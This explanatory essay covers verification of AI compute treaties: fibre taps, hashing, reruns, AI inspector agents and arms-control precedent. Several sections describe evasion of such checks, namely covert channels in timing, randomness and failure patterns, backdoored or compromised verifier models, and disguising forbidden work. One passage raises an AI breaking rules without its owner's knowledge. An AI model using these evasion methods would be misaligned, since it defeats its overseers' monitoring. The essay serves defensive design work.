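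One shared part is a fibre splitter, made of glass strands fused together so that light entering one leaves through two. Inspectors can examine it under a microscope, and it has no circuits that could contain a hidden switch. Another is a one-way link, with a laser only at the sending end and a light sensor only at the receiving end. The host can add splitters to watch for light travelling the wrong way. Either side can remove one of these parts without notice and take it to a laboratory.

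The system collects evidence continuously but later evaluates only a small sample of it. Taps on the fibres between the AI chips and the outside world copy all the traffic, hash it in slices, and send the inspecting party only the hashes. The taps contain no software for an attacker to exploit. A splitter gives the host a copy of each tap's output, and the host recomputes the hashes, which confirms that only hashes have left.

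A rigged tap could still hide a message in the timing or colour of its light. The host therefore passes the hashes through a relay that converts the light to an electrical signal and back, then sends it on at times the host chooses. The relay could change the hashes, so another splitter gives the inspecting party a copy of the relay's output to compare with what its tap sent.

The host could also hide messages in the numbers that a computer is supposed to pick at random for each network connection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which Cankaya co-wrote, replaces these with numbers that the two sides generate together. Each side publishes a commitment to a random number before either reveals its own. If the host's number is 1011 and the inspecting party's is 0110, they write a 1 wherever the two differ and a 0 elsewhere, which gives 1101. The result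 is random as long as one of the two numbers was.

### One request, from capture to verdict

Suppose a customer asks an AI model in the monitored data centre to translate a contract.

1. The request arrives over a tapped fibre and the reply leaves the same way. The tap sends out hashes of all the traffic, which includes other customers' data.
2. Both parties store the hashes and note when each one arrived. The tap does not send the time itself, because the last digits could hide a message.
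3. The host keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of what it claims the hashes cover. One entry might read "hashes 4,001 to 4,004: reply to request 812".
4. Weeks later, the inspecting party picks those hashes at random and sends their numbers into the building over a one-way link.
5. The host supplies the traffic behind them, the manifest entry, and the conditions that affect rounding, such as the batch size. Splitters deliver all this to three small computer clusters, which belong to the host, the inspecting party and a third party.
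6. Each cluster hashes the traffic, reconstructs the request and the reply, and reruns the model.
7. Each cluster judges whether the work was allowed.
8. The clusters compare their results. If they agree, the result leaves through the host's relay. A pass names only the hashes that the inspecting party picked, and a failure can point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

The process can stop early for three reasons. If the host cannot produce traffic that matches its hash, it fails the check. If the rerun gives a different reply, the host may have lied or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so an investigation follows. If the clusters disagree, no result leaves the building and an investigation follows.

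The number of checks doesn't have to grow with the size of the data centre. In one of Cankaya's examples, a site with 200,000 chips handles 17 billion requests a day. If about 11,000 checks a day found no violations, that would show with 95 percent confidence that less than 0.028 percent of the requests broke the rules, equivalent to the work of about 56 chips. This assumes that a check never misses a violation, which is much more plausible for the rerun in step 6 than for the judgment in step 7.

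Storing the traffic is also affordable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that a site with 100,000 chips would need at most 1,260 petabytes of storage a year, on disks costing about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data centre.

### A small controller and a fast machine

Rerunning a large model takes fast chips, which are too complex for even their owner to fully trust. Cankaya therefore splits each cluster into a fast machine that nobody has to trust and a small controller that gives it work. The controller is simple enough for its owner to check thoroughly.

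Suppose the host claims that one activation in the original run was 0.731. The controller sends the fast machine the weights and the customer's request, but not the number 0.731, because a rigged machine could copy it. If the machine returns 0.731, it has probably done the calculation. A real check would compare a long list of activations, so a lucky guess would be practically impossible.

TrustGuard, an earlier research project that Cankaya cites, shows that such a controller can be small. Its prototype circuit repeats an untrusted processor's arithmetic before letting any output leave. The design is 3,543 lines long, which an engineer reading 200 lines a day could finish in 18 days.

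Withholding the answer works less well if the host and the maker of the fast machine collude, because the host also supplies the record. It could hide the expected activations, or a short code for them, in the record for the rigged machine to find. Buying the three clusters' fast machines from different manufacturers would make this harder.

The method also needs an expected answer that the machine can't predict. The host always claims that its work is lawful, so if a fast machine ran the judgment in step 7, the expected answer would always be "consistent", and a rigged machine could output that every time.

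### Which model each side would run

Checking some treaty rules takes no judgment. For example, a cluster can confirm that the host ran an approved model by comparing the hash of the model's weights with a list of approved hashes. Other rules need judgment, such as a ban on using an approved model for fraud. For these, Cankaya suggests "inspector agents", AI systems that read the evidence and give a verdict. Cankaya considers an approved model doing forbidden work the hardest violation to catch.

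Cankaya cites an inspector agent that Hausenloy and Li built from the language model Claude. It reads measurements such as a chip's power use, memory use and temperature, then reports a verdict with its confidence and evidence. In a demonstration, it classified work as training or ordinary use and judged the size of the model. Determining what the work was for is much harder.

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) comes closer to judging purpose. Its AI auditor reads private files and can answer only true, false, unsure or error. But both sides have to trust this single auditor, which runs inside a protected area of a chip. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes a similar arrangement with one open-source model. Neither proposal avoids premise 1.

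Cankaya doesn't specify which model each side should run as its inspector agent, which largely determines whether the design avoids premise 1. If both sides ran the same model, the comparison would expose tampering with the calculation but not a backdoor in the model, as with ordinary reruns, so both sides would still have to trust the same verifier.

Alternatively, each side could run its own model. The inspecting party would not have to worry about a backdoor planted by its rival, and it could keep its model secret so that the host could not search privately for disguises that fool it. It could also recheck old records with a better model later, because the host's commitments would prevent anyone from changing the records in the meantime. A host that wanted to cheat would therefore have to fool future models as well as the current one. This is a good reason to doubt premise 1, even for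 questions of judgment.

Secrecy creates a problem for the host, however. The host can recompute a hash or rerun a known model, but it can't check whether a secret model really produced the answer "investigate". It can only limit the number of possible answers.

### When the devices disagree

Disagreements about calculations are relatively easy to settle. *Verde* showed that a slow, simple referee can find the first operation where two runs differ and recompute it.

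Disagreements about judgments have no such operation to check. The host's model may output "consistent" for a job while the inspecting party's model outputs "investigate", even though both outputs were computed correctly from the models' weights. The host also has an incentive to bring a model that never outputs "investigate", so the inspecting party learns nothing when that model outputs "consistent". The inspecting party's model in effect makes the decision alone if every disagreement leads to an investigation, and the host's model does if disagreements have no consequences.

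The third party's cluster could break the tie, but then both governments would have to trust its model whenever the two sides disagreed. Few countries train leading AI models, so a neutral country might end up running a model from the United States or China.

A better approach is to ignore the votes and make the models cite evidence that people can check, as with a certificate of violation. People would still have to decide cases where both sides accept the evidence but disagree about what it means. Two opaque models can identify those cases, but their disagreement alone doesn't show which is right.

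### Leaks and false alarms

If the inspecting party's device is rigged, it can leak information by giving a wrong result. The comparison then fails, and the inspecting party learns one bit from the absence of a result. Cankaya suggests agreeing on a maximum number of such faults, above which the host can demand an explanation.

Even a small allowance for failures can leak a lot, because the device can encode information in which checks it fails. If it may fail ten times in 10,000 checks, the selection of those ten can carry about 111 bits. At 10,000 checks a month, it could leak a 256-bit encryption key in three months. The parties could instead release only the monthly number of failures, which carries less than four bits, and let a joint team inside the building trace the faults.

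Accidental faults are also a problem because they look like cheating. A hash can fail to match because the host changed a record, a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, or the software mishandled an unusual case. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms and agree on a procedure for investigating them, but the draft doesn't include one.

The design relies on deterrence, which works only if the inspecting party takes alarms seriously. Cankaya assumes that the host wants to keep its cheating secret and so has to avoid detection every time.

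A reader commenting on the online version of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* pointed out a weakness in this reasoning. Inspector agents will raise false alarms, and a host could hide its violations among them until the inspecting party learned to ignore the alarms. Suppose the inspecting party examines 1,000 jobs a month, one of which is forbidden. If its model flags 80 percent of forbidden jobs and 2 percent of lawful ones, only about one flag in 26 will be genuine. The objection is fair, and comparing hashes more carefully would not answer it.

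Another commenter noted that the draft considers only cheating by humans. An AI system that broke the rules without its owner's knowledge might not care about punishment, so the threat of detection might not deter it.

### The side with the weaker model

Separate models also favour the government with better AI. As a host, it could disguise violations in ways its rival's model would miss. As an inspecting party, it could catch more violations and understand more of the secrets in its rival's records.

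The stronger side might not be able to use its full advantage. The clusters sit in the host's building, so a government that ran its best model there would leave the weights on its rival's territory. It might instead send an older model or one with public weights, which the host could study at home. The weaker side could borrow its rival's model, but then it would have to trust that model. It could also rely more on human inspectors, who could read only a small part of the evidence.

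### Guarding the building

Comparing outputs is pointless if data can leave some other way. Cankaya would have the parties continuously monitor the outside of the data centre, the cables, and everyone who enters. Sensors would detect radio signals and sound. The parties would also inspect the splitters and other simple parts at random.

The host and the inspecting party have different tolerances for leaks. A host gains little from forbidden work if it can smuggle out only a few bits. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*, the host can still leak about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures, and up to 40 million bits a second in the wording of AI replies if reruns are only approximate. The faked failures are a minor problem, but the higher rate is enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

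The inspecting party's devices are more dangerous because they handle the host's weights and customer data, and Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter. The clusters might fill only three server racks, a small area to guard. But every additional data centre needs another guarded room, and the draft leaves open how to power these rooms, install the devices, or load data and software safely.

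Cankaya also suggests a check for hidden work inside the chips. The inspecting party fills a machine's memory with random data and asks for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. Reading local memory takes about 0.1 to 0.2 millionths of a second, while fetching the data from another machine takes 1 to 2 millionths. A late answer would suggest that something else was using the memory. According to Cankaya, nobody has demonstrated that a probe on the network can tell local memory from another machine's.

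### Other ways to combine checks

A simplified version of this design, nicknamed the "Glass Perimeter", uses two computers instead of three. The host and the inspecting party each rerun the sampled work, and a neutral party's computer or a team of people comes in only if the results differ. This puts fewer foreign devices beside the host's secrets, but it postpones deciding who settles a dispute.

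Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of evidence: security features built into chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all of them. But both sides must vet their taps and trust their small clusters. Cankaya's three clusters avoid the need for shared trust, but they all examine the same record, and a convincing false record could get past all of them. A whistleblower who had helped to write it could still expose it.

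The two approaches could work together. Baker and colleagues expect the layers that rely on people to be ready first, though whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

### What exists so far

Nobody has built the whole system. Many of its parts exist, but mostly for other purposes. Cankaya's draft and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* list what is still missing.

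| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre splitters and taps | Commercial products; Frankfurt's stock exchange uses 60 tapping devices | Tests on the fastest links inside AI clusters |
| Removal of hidden messages from traffic | A reprogrammed network switch at Rice University | A version in fixed circuits that rivals can cross-check |
| Exact reruns | Software that imitates four Nvidia chips | A fast version, and one for training |
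| Small controller | TrustGuard's prototype circuit | A controller for rerunning AI models |
| Inspector agents | Demonstrations such as Hausenloy and Li's | Tests against a state trying to fool them |
| Three-cluster evaluation room | Written description | A prototype |

The tap design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* is still a concept. A simulation handled 39 million bits a second, about 2,600 times slower than a typical link at the edge of a data centre, though other researchers have built traffic-scrubbing devices that keep up with such links. The tap's designers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. Amodo Design, an engineering firm, is working on a device that hashes the traffic from a tap. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* explains that engineers first have to decide what to hash, for example whole packets or only their contents.

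Verification of training is further behind. Training traffic is much heavier and stays mostly inside the data centre, out of reach of taps at the edge. Cankaya would begin with ordinary use of finished models and rely on audits of those models until the parties can check training directly, and Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* recommends limiting the first pilots to such use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, likewise describes proving which version of a model is running as technically tractable and commercially useful.

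## How much doubt a treaty can tolerate

None of these methods removes all doubt, and governments have never required them to. A 1977 study from the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites, describes the checks on the 1972 and 1974 arms agreements as those "deemed adequate". SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, considers certainty unobtainable and asks how much evasion would matter militarily.

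Paul Nitze, who led the American delegation when the INF talks began in 1981, explained this standard more fully a week after the treaty's signing in December 1987. In his speech, included in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), he said that verification should reveal any militarily significant violation in time for the United States to respond. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) quotes a version in which the response should "deny the other side the benefit of the violation".

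Nitze conceded that the Soviet Union might hide a missile. Only a right to inspect anywhere at any time, with no refusals, would offer any hope of ruling that out, and he did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same right in the United States. But he argued that the Soviet Union could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the United States noticing. Without these activities, the missiles would have little military value.

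Nitze's argument is weaker for AI because a trained model is a file, which a host could copy to a disk, test in private and keep for years. Mark Daley of Western University in Canada warns in War on the Rocks that detecting a forbidden training run after the host has copied the model provides "information, not a warning". To meet Nitze's standard, the inspecting party would have to detect the run while it was still running.

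A state would also have to be willing to act on a violation. The INF inspections ended in 2001, which according to The Foreign Service Journal (2020) left the treaty vulnerable to the Russian violation that American officials became aware of after 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that the Trump administration spent 2017 reviewing how to respond. The administration withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Deep Cuts' *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* calls effective responses probably the weakest part of verification.

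### Three inspections or seven

The 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban failed partly over how many sites of suspicious tremors inspectors could visit each year. The United States had lowered its demand to ten and then to seven, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, while the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that officials in the Kennedy administration also disagreed about the number.

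The two sides did discuss the technical questions. The State Department's *258. Editorial Note* describes ten private meetings in January 1963, at which Soviet envoys handed over a list of 73 seismic stations and both sides exchanged data on background noise at possible sites. The Soviet government ended the meetings on 31 January and moved the talks to a larger conference. American officials thought the Soviet government still wanted a ban but was hoping other countries would press Washington for easier terms.

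Daley points out that both three and seven were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. A hypothetical example shows why science could not have settled the matter. If five of a year's 100 unexplained tremors were secret tests, inspectors who visited three at random would have a 14 percent chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven visits would raise the chance to 31 percent. They would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. But seismology cannot determine whether 14 percent is enough to deter a government from testing, or whether the extra 17 percentage points are worth four more visits by foreign officers.

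Because the standard is political, opponents of a treaty can set it too high on purpose. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* cites Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in the SALT I talks. Smith wrote that President Nixon told him to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads, and that Nixon must have known they would almost certainly refuse.

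Politics also helps explain which treaties have strong verification. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the access inspectors get and whether inspections happen automatically. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than the others, but the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19. The highest scores went to START I, New START and the INF Treaty, all between Washington and Moscow, which had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, so they are a rough guide.

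### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley's main argument is that improving one part of verification can make another part worse. Suppose a host reports its total chip use every day, and the inspecting party compares the totals with a limit. Better software might also infer from the totals how often a laboratory starts new experiments and how reliable its chips are. The host might then agree to report only monthly totals, which could hide more cheating. Critics in the inspecting party's country would point to the extra doubt and demand inspections, which the host fears more than daily reporting.

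In 1963 the Harvard Crimson reported that recent advances in seismology had made the American insistence on inspections look unwarranted, because better instruments reduced the need for inspectors on site. But seismic waves cross borders and reveal little except the explosion, while records from a data centre mix the evidence with the host's secrets. Daley's worry about exposing those secrets is therefore more serious for data centres. He wants monitoring systems that let the host check exactly what information leaves, and he accepts that nobody knows whether they would work against a determined state.

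In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) warn against planning for the worst case. They argue that governments find it harder to set aside worst-case scenarios as the possible consequences grow, as with the American fear of a Soviet first strike. They also think the main obstacle to verifying nuclear agreements has been politics more than technology. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* similarly argues that the severity of an outcome is little guide to its probability.

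Worst-case planning would rule out every verifier in the data-centre agreement and leave the government with no verification. An official who assumed that any large neural network contained a backdoor would reject the capable verifier, and one who also assumed that the host could get round every readable rule would reject the simple verifier too. The alternative is to estimate how often each verifier would fail.

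### A worked comparison

This comparison uses invented numbers. The host's data centres produce several million records a month, and one in 1,000 describes forbidden work. Each month the parties draw 5,000 records at random, which include five forbidden ones on average. A simple verifier, whose rules both sides have read, detects 30 percent of forbidden records. An opaque verifier, a large neural network, detects 90 percent.

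For the simple verifier, the chance that any one sampled record exposes the host is 0.001 × 0.3, or 0.03 percent. The chance that none of the 5,000 sampled records exposes the host is 0.9997^5,000, or about 22 percent, so the simple verifier detects the cheating about 78 percent of the time. The same calculation for the opaque verifier, with 0.9991 in place of 0.9997, gives a detection rate of about 99 percent.

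Suppose there is a probability *q* that someone on the host's side has compromised the opaque verifier, and that a compromised verifier never reports a violation. The opaque verifier then detects the cheating with probability (1 − *q*) × 99 percent, which is 89 percent when *q* is 10 percent and 69 percent when *q* is 30 percent. It does worse than the simple verifier once *q* passes about 21 percent.

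That break-even point depends heavily on how much cheating the parties need to detect and how many records they sample.

| Forbidden records | Records sampled | Simple verifier detects | Opaque verifier detects, if not compromised | Break-even chance of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 78% | 99% | 21% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15,000 | 99% | almost 100% | 1% |
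| 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 14% | 36% | 62% |

If only large violations matter, the simple verifier is good enough, and any risk of sabotage is a reason to prefer it. The opaque verifier has a clear advantage when small violations matter, though even without sabotage it would miss most of them in a single month. Choosing a row means deciding which violations are significant, the same judgement needed to apply Nitze's standard.

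Both verifiers will also sometimes flag lawful work. If one in 10,000 lawful records triggers a false alarm, a month's sample has about a 39 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. If a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the host is cheating at the rate in the example, a month with at least one flag should raise that estimate to only about 20 percent, whichever verifier it uses. That would be reason enough to look more closely at the flagged record, but an automatic penalty would be reckless.

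### What more samples can and cannot fix

The simple verifier's misses are partly due to chance, because a month's sample may contain few forbidden records or only ones it doesn't recognise. Larger samples reduce the role of chance. With 15,000 records, the simple verifier does as well as an honest opaque verifier does with 5,000. Three months of ordinary samples have the same effect, if the violation lasts that long and the inspecting party can wait.

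Because a single compromise would affect every record, a 10 percent chance that the opaque verifier ignores the host's forbidden work limits the chance of detection to at most 90 percent, even if the parties sample five million records. Larger samples also produce more false alarms. At 15,000 records a month, an honest host would face an average of 18 a year, and each could expose lawful work to inspectors. Better detection would therefore bring more intrusion, which is a small version of Daley's problem.

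The simple verifier has a similar weakness. The calculation assumes that it recognises a random 30 percent of forbidden records, but the host can read its rules. If the host gave forbidden jobs only the features that the rules overlook, the detection rate could fall to nearly zero, and larger samples would not help. The parties would therefore have to measure the rate against engineers who knew the rules and were trying to evade them, rather than on ordinary test cases, and use rules about things that are hard to disguise, such as total chip-hours.

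### Deterring a host that must stay hidden

A verifier can prevent cheating without catching every violation, because a host that cheats for months has to escape detection every month. Against the simple verifier in the example, the host has about a 1 percent chance of going undetected for three months. Even a verifier with a 10 percent chance of detecting the cheating each month would have about a 72 percent chance of detecting it within a year.

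A host deciding whether to cheat for one month would compare what it could gain with what it would lose if caught. With a 78 percent chance of detection, cheating is worthwhile only if the gain is more than about 3.5 times the loss. At 99 percent, the gain would have to be about 90 times the loss. The simple verifier might therefore deter a host that has a lot to lose, but not one that expects a decisive military advantage from a single training run. If other governments rarely punish violations, the loss is small and even the opaque verifier may deter little cheating.

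Deterrence depends on what the host believes about its chance of getting caught. A host that has planted a backdoor knows that the opaque verifier will miss its cheating, so the 99 percent figure reassures the inspecting party without deterring the host. But uncertainty about detection can deter a host. Mittelsteadt notes that a mechanism can reduce harm even if it doesn't guarantee timely detection, as long as a potential cheat can't be sure how likely discovery is. A host that had compromised one verifier would still have to worry about a second that the inspecting party had built itself and kept secret.

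### Running both verifiers

The two verifiers can also check the same records, with a flag from either one leading to an investigation. If their misses are unrelated, together they recognise 93 percent of forbidden records. If there is a 20 percent chance that the opaque verifier is compromised, the pair detects the cheating about 95 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the opaque verifier alone and 78 percent for the simple one. Even if the opaque verifier is compromised and flags nothing, the simple verifier still detects the cheating 78 percent of the time.

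Requiring both verifiers to flag a record before anyone investigated would make detection less likely. Both would flag only 27 percent of forbidden records, which gives a 74 percent chance of detection even when neither verifier is compromised, and a compromised verifier could block every investigation. However, this rule would almost eliminate false alarms, whereas acting on either flag raises the monthly chance of a false alarm from 39 to 63 percent.

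Running both verifiers can also reveal sabotage. Suppose the simple verifier flags three records that inspectors confirm show forbidden work, but the opaque verifier has passed all three. If its misses are independent, an uncompromised verifier would do that one time in 1,000. A government that had put the chance of compromise at 10 percent should then raise it to about 99 percent. A careful host would avoid detection by using its trigger only on records that the simple verifier's rules overlook.

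#### Using the opaque verifier only to direct inspectors

The parties could also agree not to treat the opaque verifier's output as evidence. Its flags would only determine which records human inspectors read, and the inspectors would draw their own conclusions from those records. As with certificates for violations, it would not matter who built the system that found a record. An absence of flags would not clear the host either, so the simple verifier would keep running and people would still make a few random checks.

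Using an opaque verifier to choose records for inspection makes good use of scarce inspectors. If they could read 50 records a month and picked them at random, they would have only about a 5 percent chance of finding a forbidden one. In a month of cheating, an honest verifier would flag about five records on average, most of them forbidden. The inspectors could read all five and still have time for random checks.

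The arrangement helps the inspecting party more than the host. Every false alarm, accidental or planted, brings people into contact with lawful secrets, so the host would probably demand a yearly limit.

The two sides could use the false alarm rate to help set the yearly limit on checks. Twelve monthly samples of 5,000 records would produce about six false alarms a year from an honest host. False alarms alone would exceed a limit of three checks in about 85 percent of years, leaving some flagged records unread, and a limit of seven in about 26 percent. If engineers halved the false alarm rate, seven checks would be enough in about 99 percent of years. Greater accuracy would reduce the need for access, as better seismology did. Engineers could measure the rate in advance, but they would need about 30,000 lawful test records without an alarm to show that it was below one in 10,000.

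### Whose estimate of compromise counts

The chance that the verifier has been compromised is the hardest number to justify. A false alarm rate can be estimated from repeated tests, but a rival either planted a fault in this verifier or did not, and there is no record of past treaty verifiers from which to estimate how often that happens. The rival knows whether it planted a fault, but if it did not, it has no way to prove that.

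Governments can't always agree even on things they can count. A February 1988 newspaper report, in the same CIA file as Nitze's speech, describes a dispute inside the Pentagon about how many SS-20 missiles the Soviet Union had. The Soviets declared 650, and Secretary of State George Shultz accepted the figure. Some officials believed the treaty would let the Soviets keep a substantial hidden force. According to the newspaper's sources, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci asked the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower his estimate. An estimate of sabotage would be even easier to push up or down, because there would be no missiles to photograph.

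The two governments do not need to agree on the chance that the verifier is compromised, because they fear different kinds of tampering. Each can make its own estimate and accept or reject the verifier. Officials within one government don't need a precise figure either. In the main example, an official who puts the chance at 2 percent and another who puts it at 15 percent should both prefer the opaque verifier to the simple one, because both figures are below 21 percent.

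An imperfect audit could change a more suspicious government's decision. Suppose the government starts by putting the chance of a planted fault at 30 percent, and its auditors would find 58 percent of such faults, the best average rate in AuditBench. If they never raise false alarms and find nothing, the estimate falls to about 15 percent. But that rate comes from faults researchers planted in a test, and a rival could choose a fault that the auditors were likely to miss.

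The chance of compromise also depends on how the treaty uses the verifier. If the opaque verifier alone decides whether the host has complied, a single successful backdoor can hide any violation, and a rival has good reason to spend years planting one. If the verifier only directs inspectors, the host could still be caught by the simple verifier, the random checks, or whatever the inspecting party runs in secret. A rival is then less likely to try, because planting the backdoor takes as much work and gains less.
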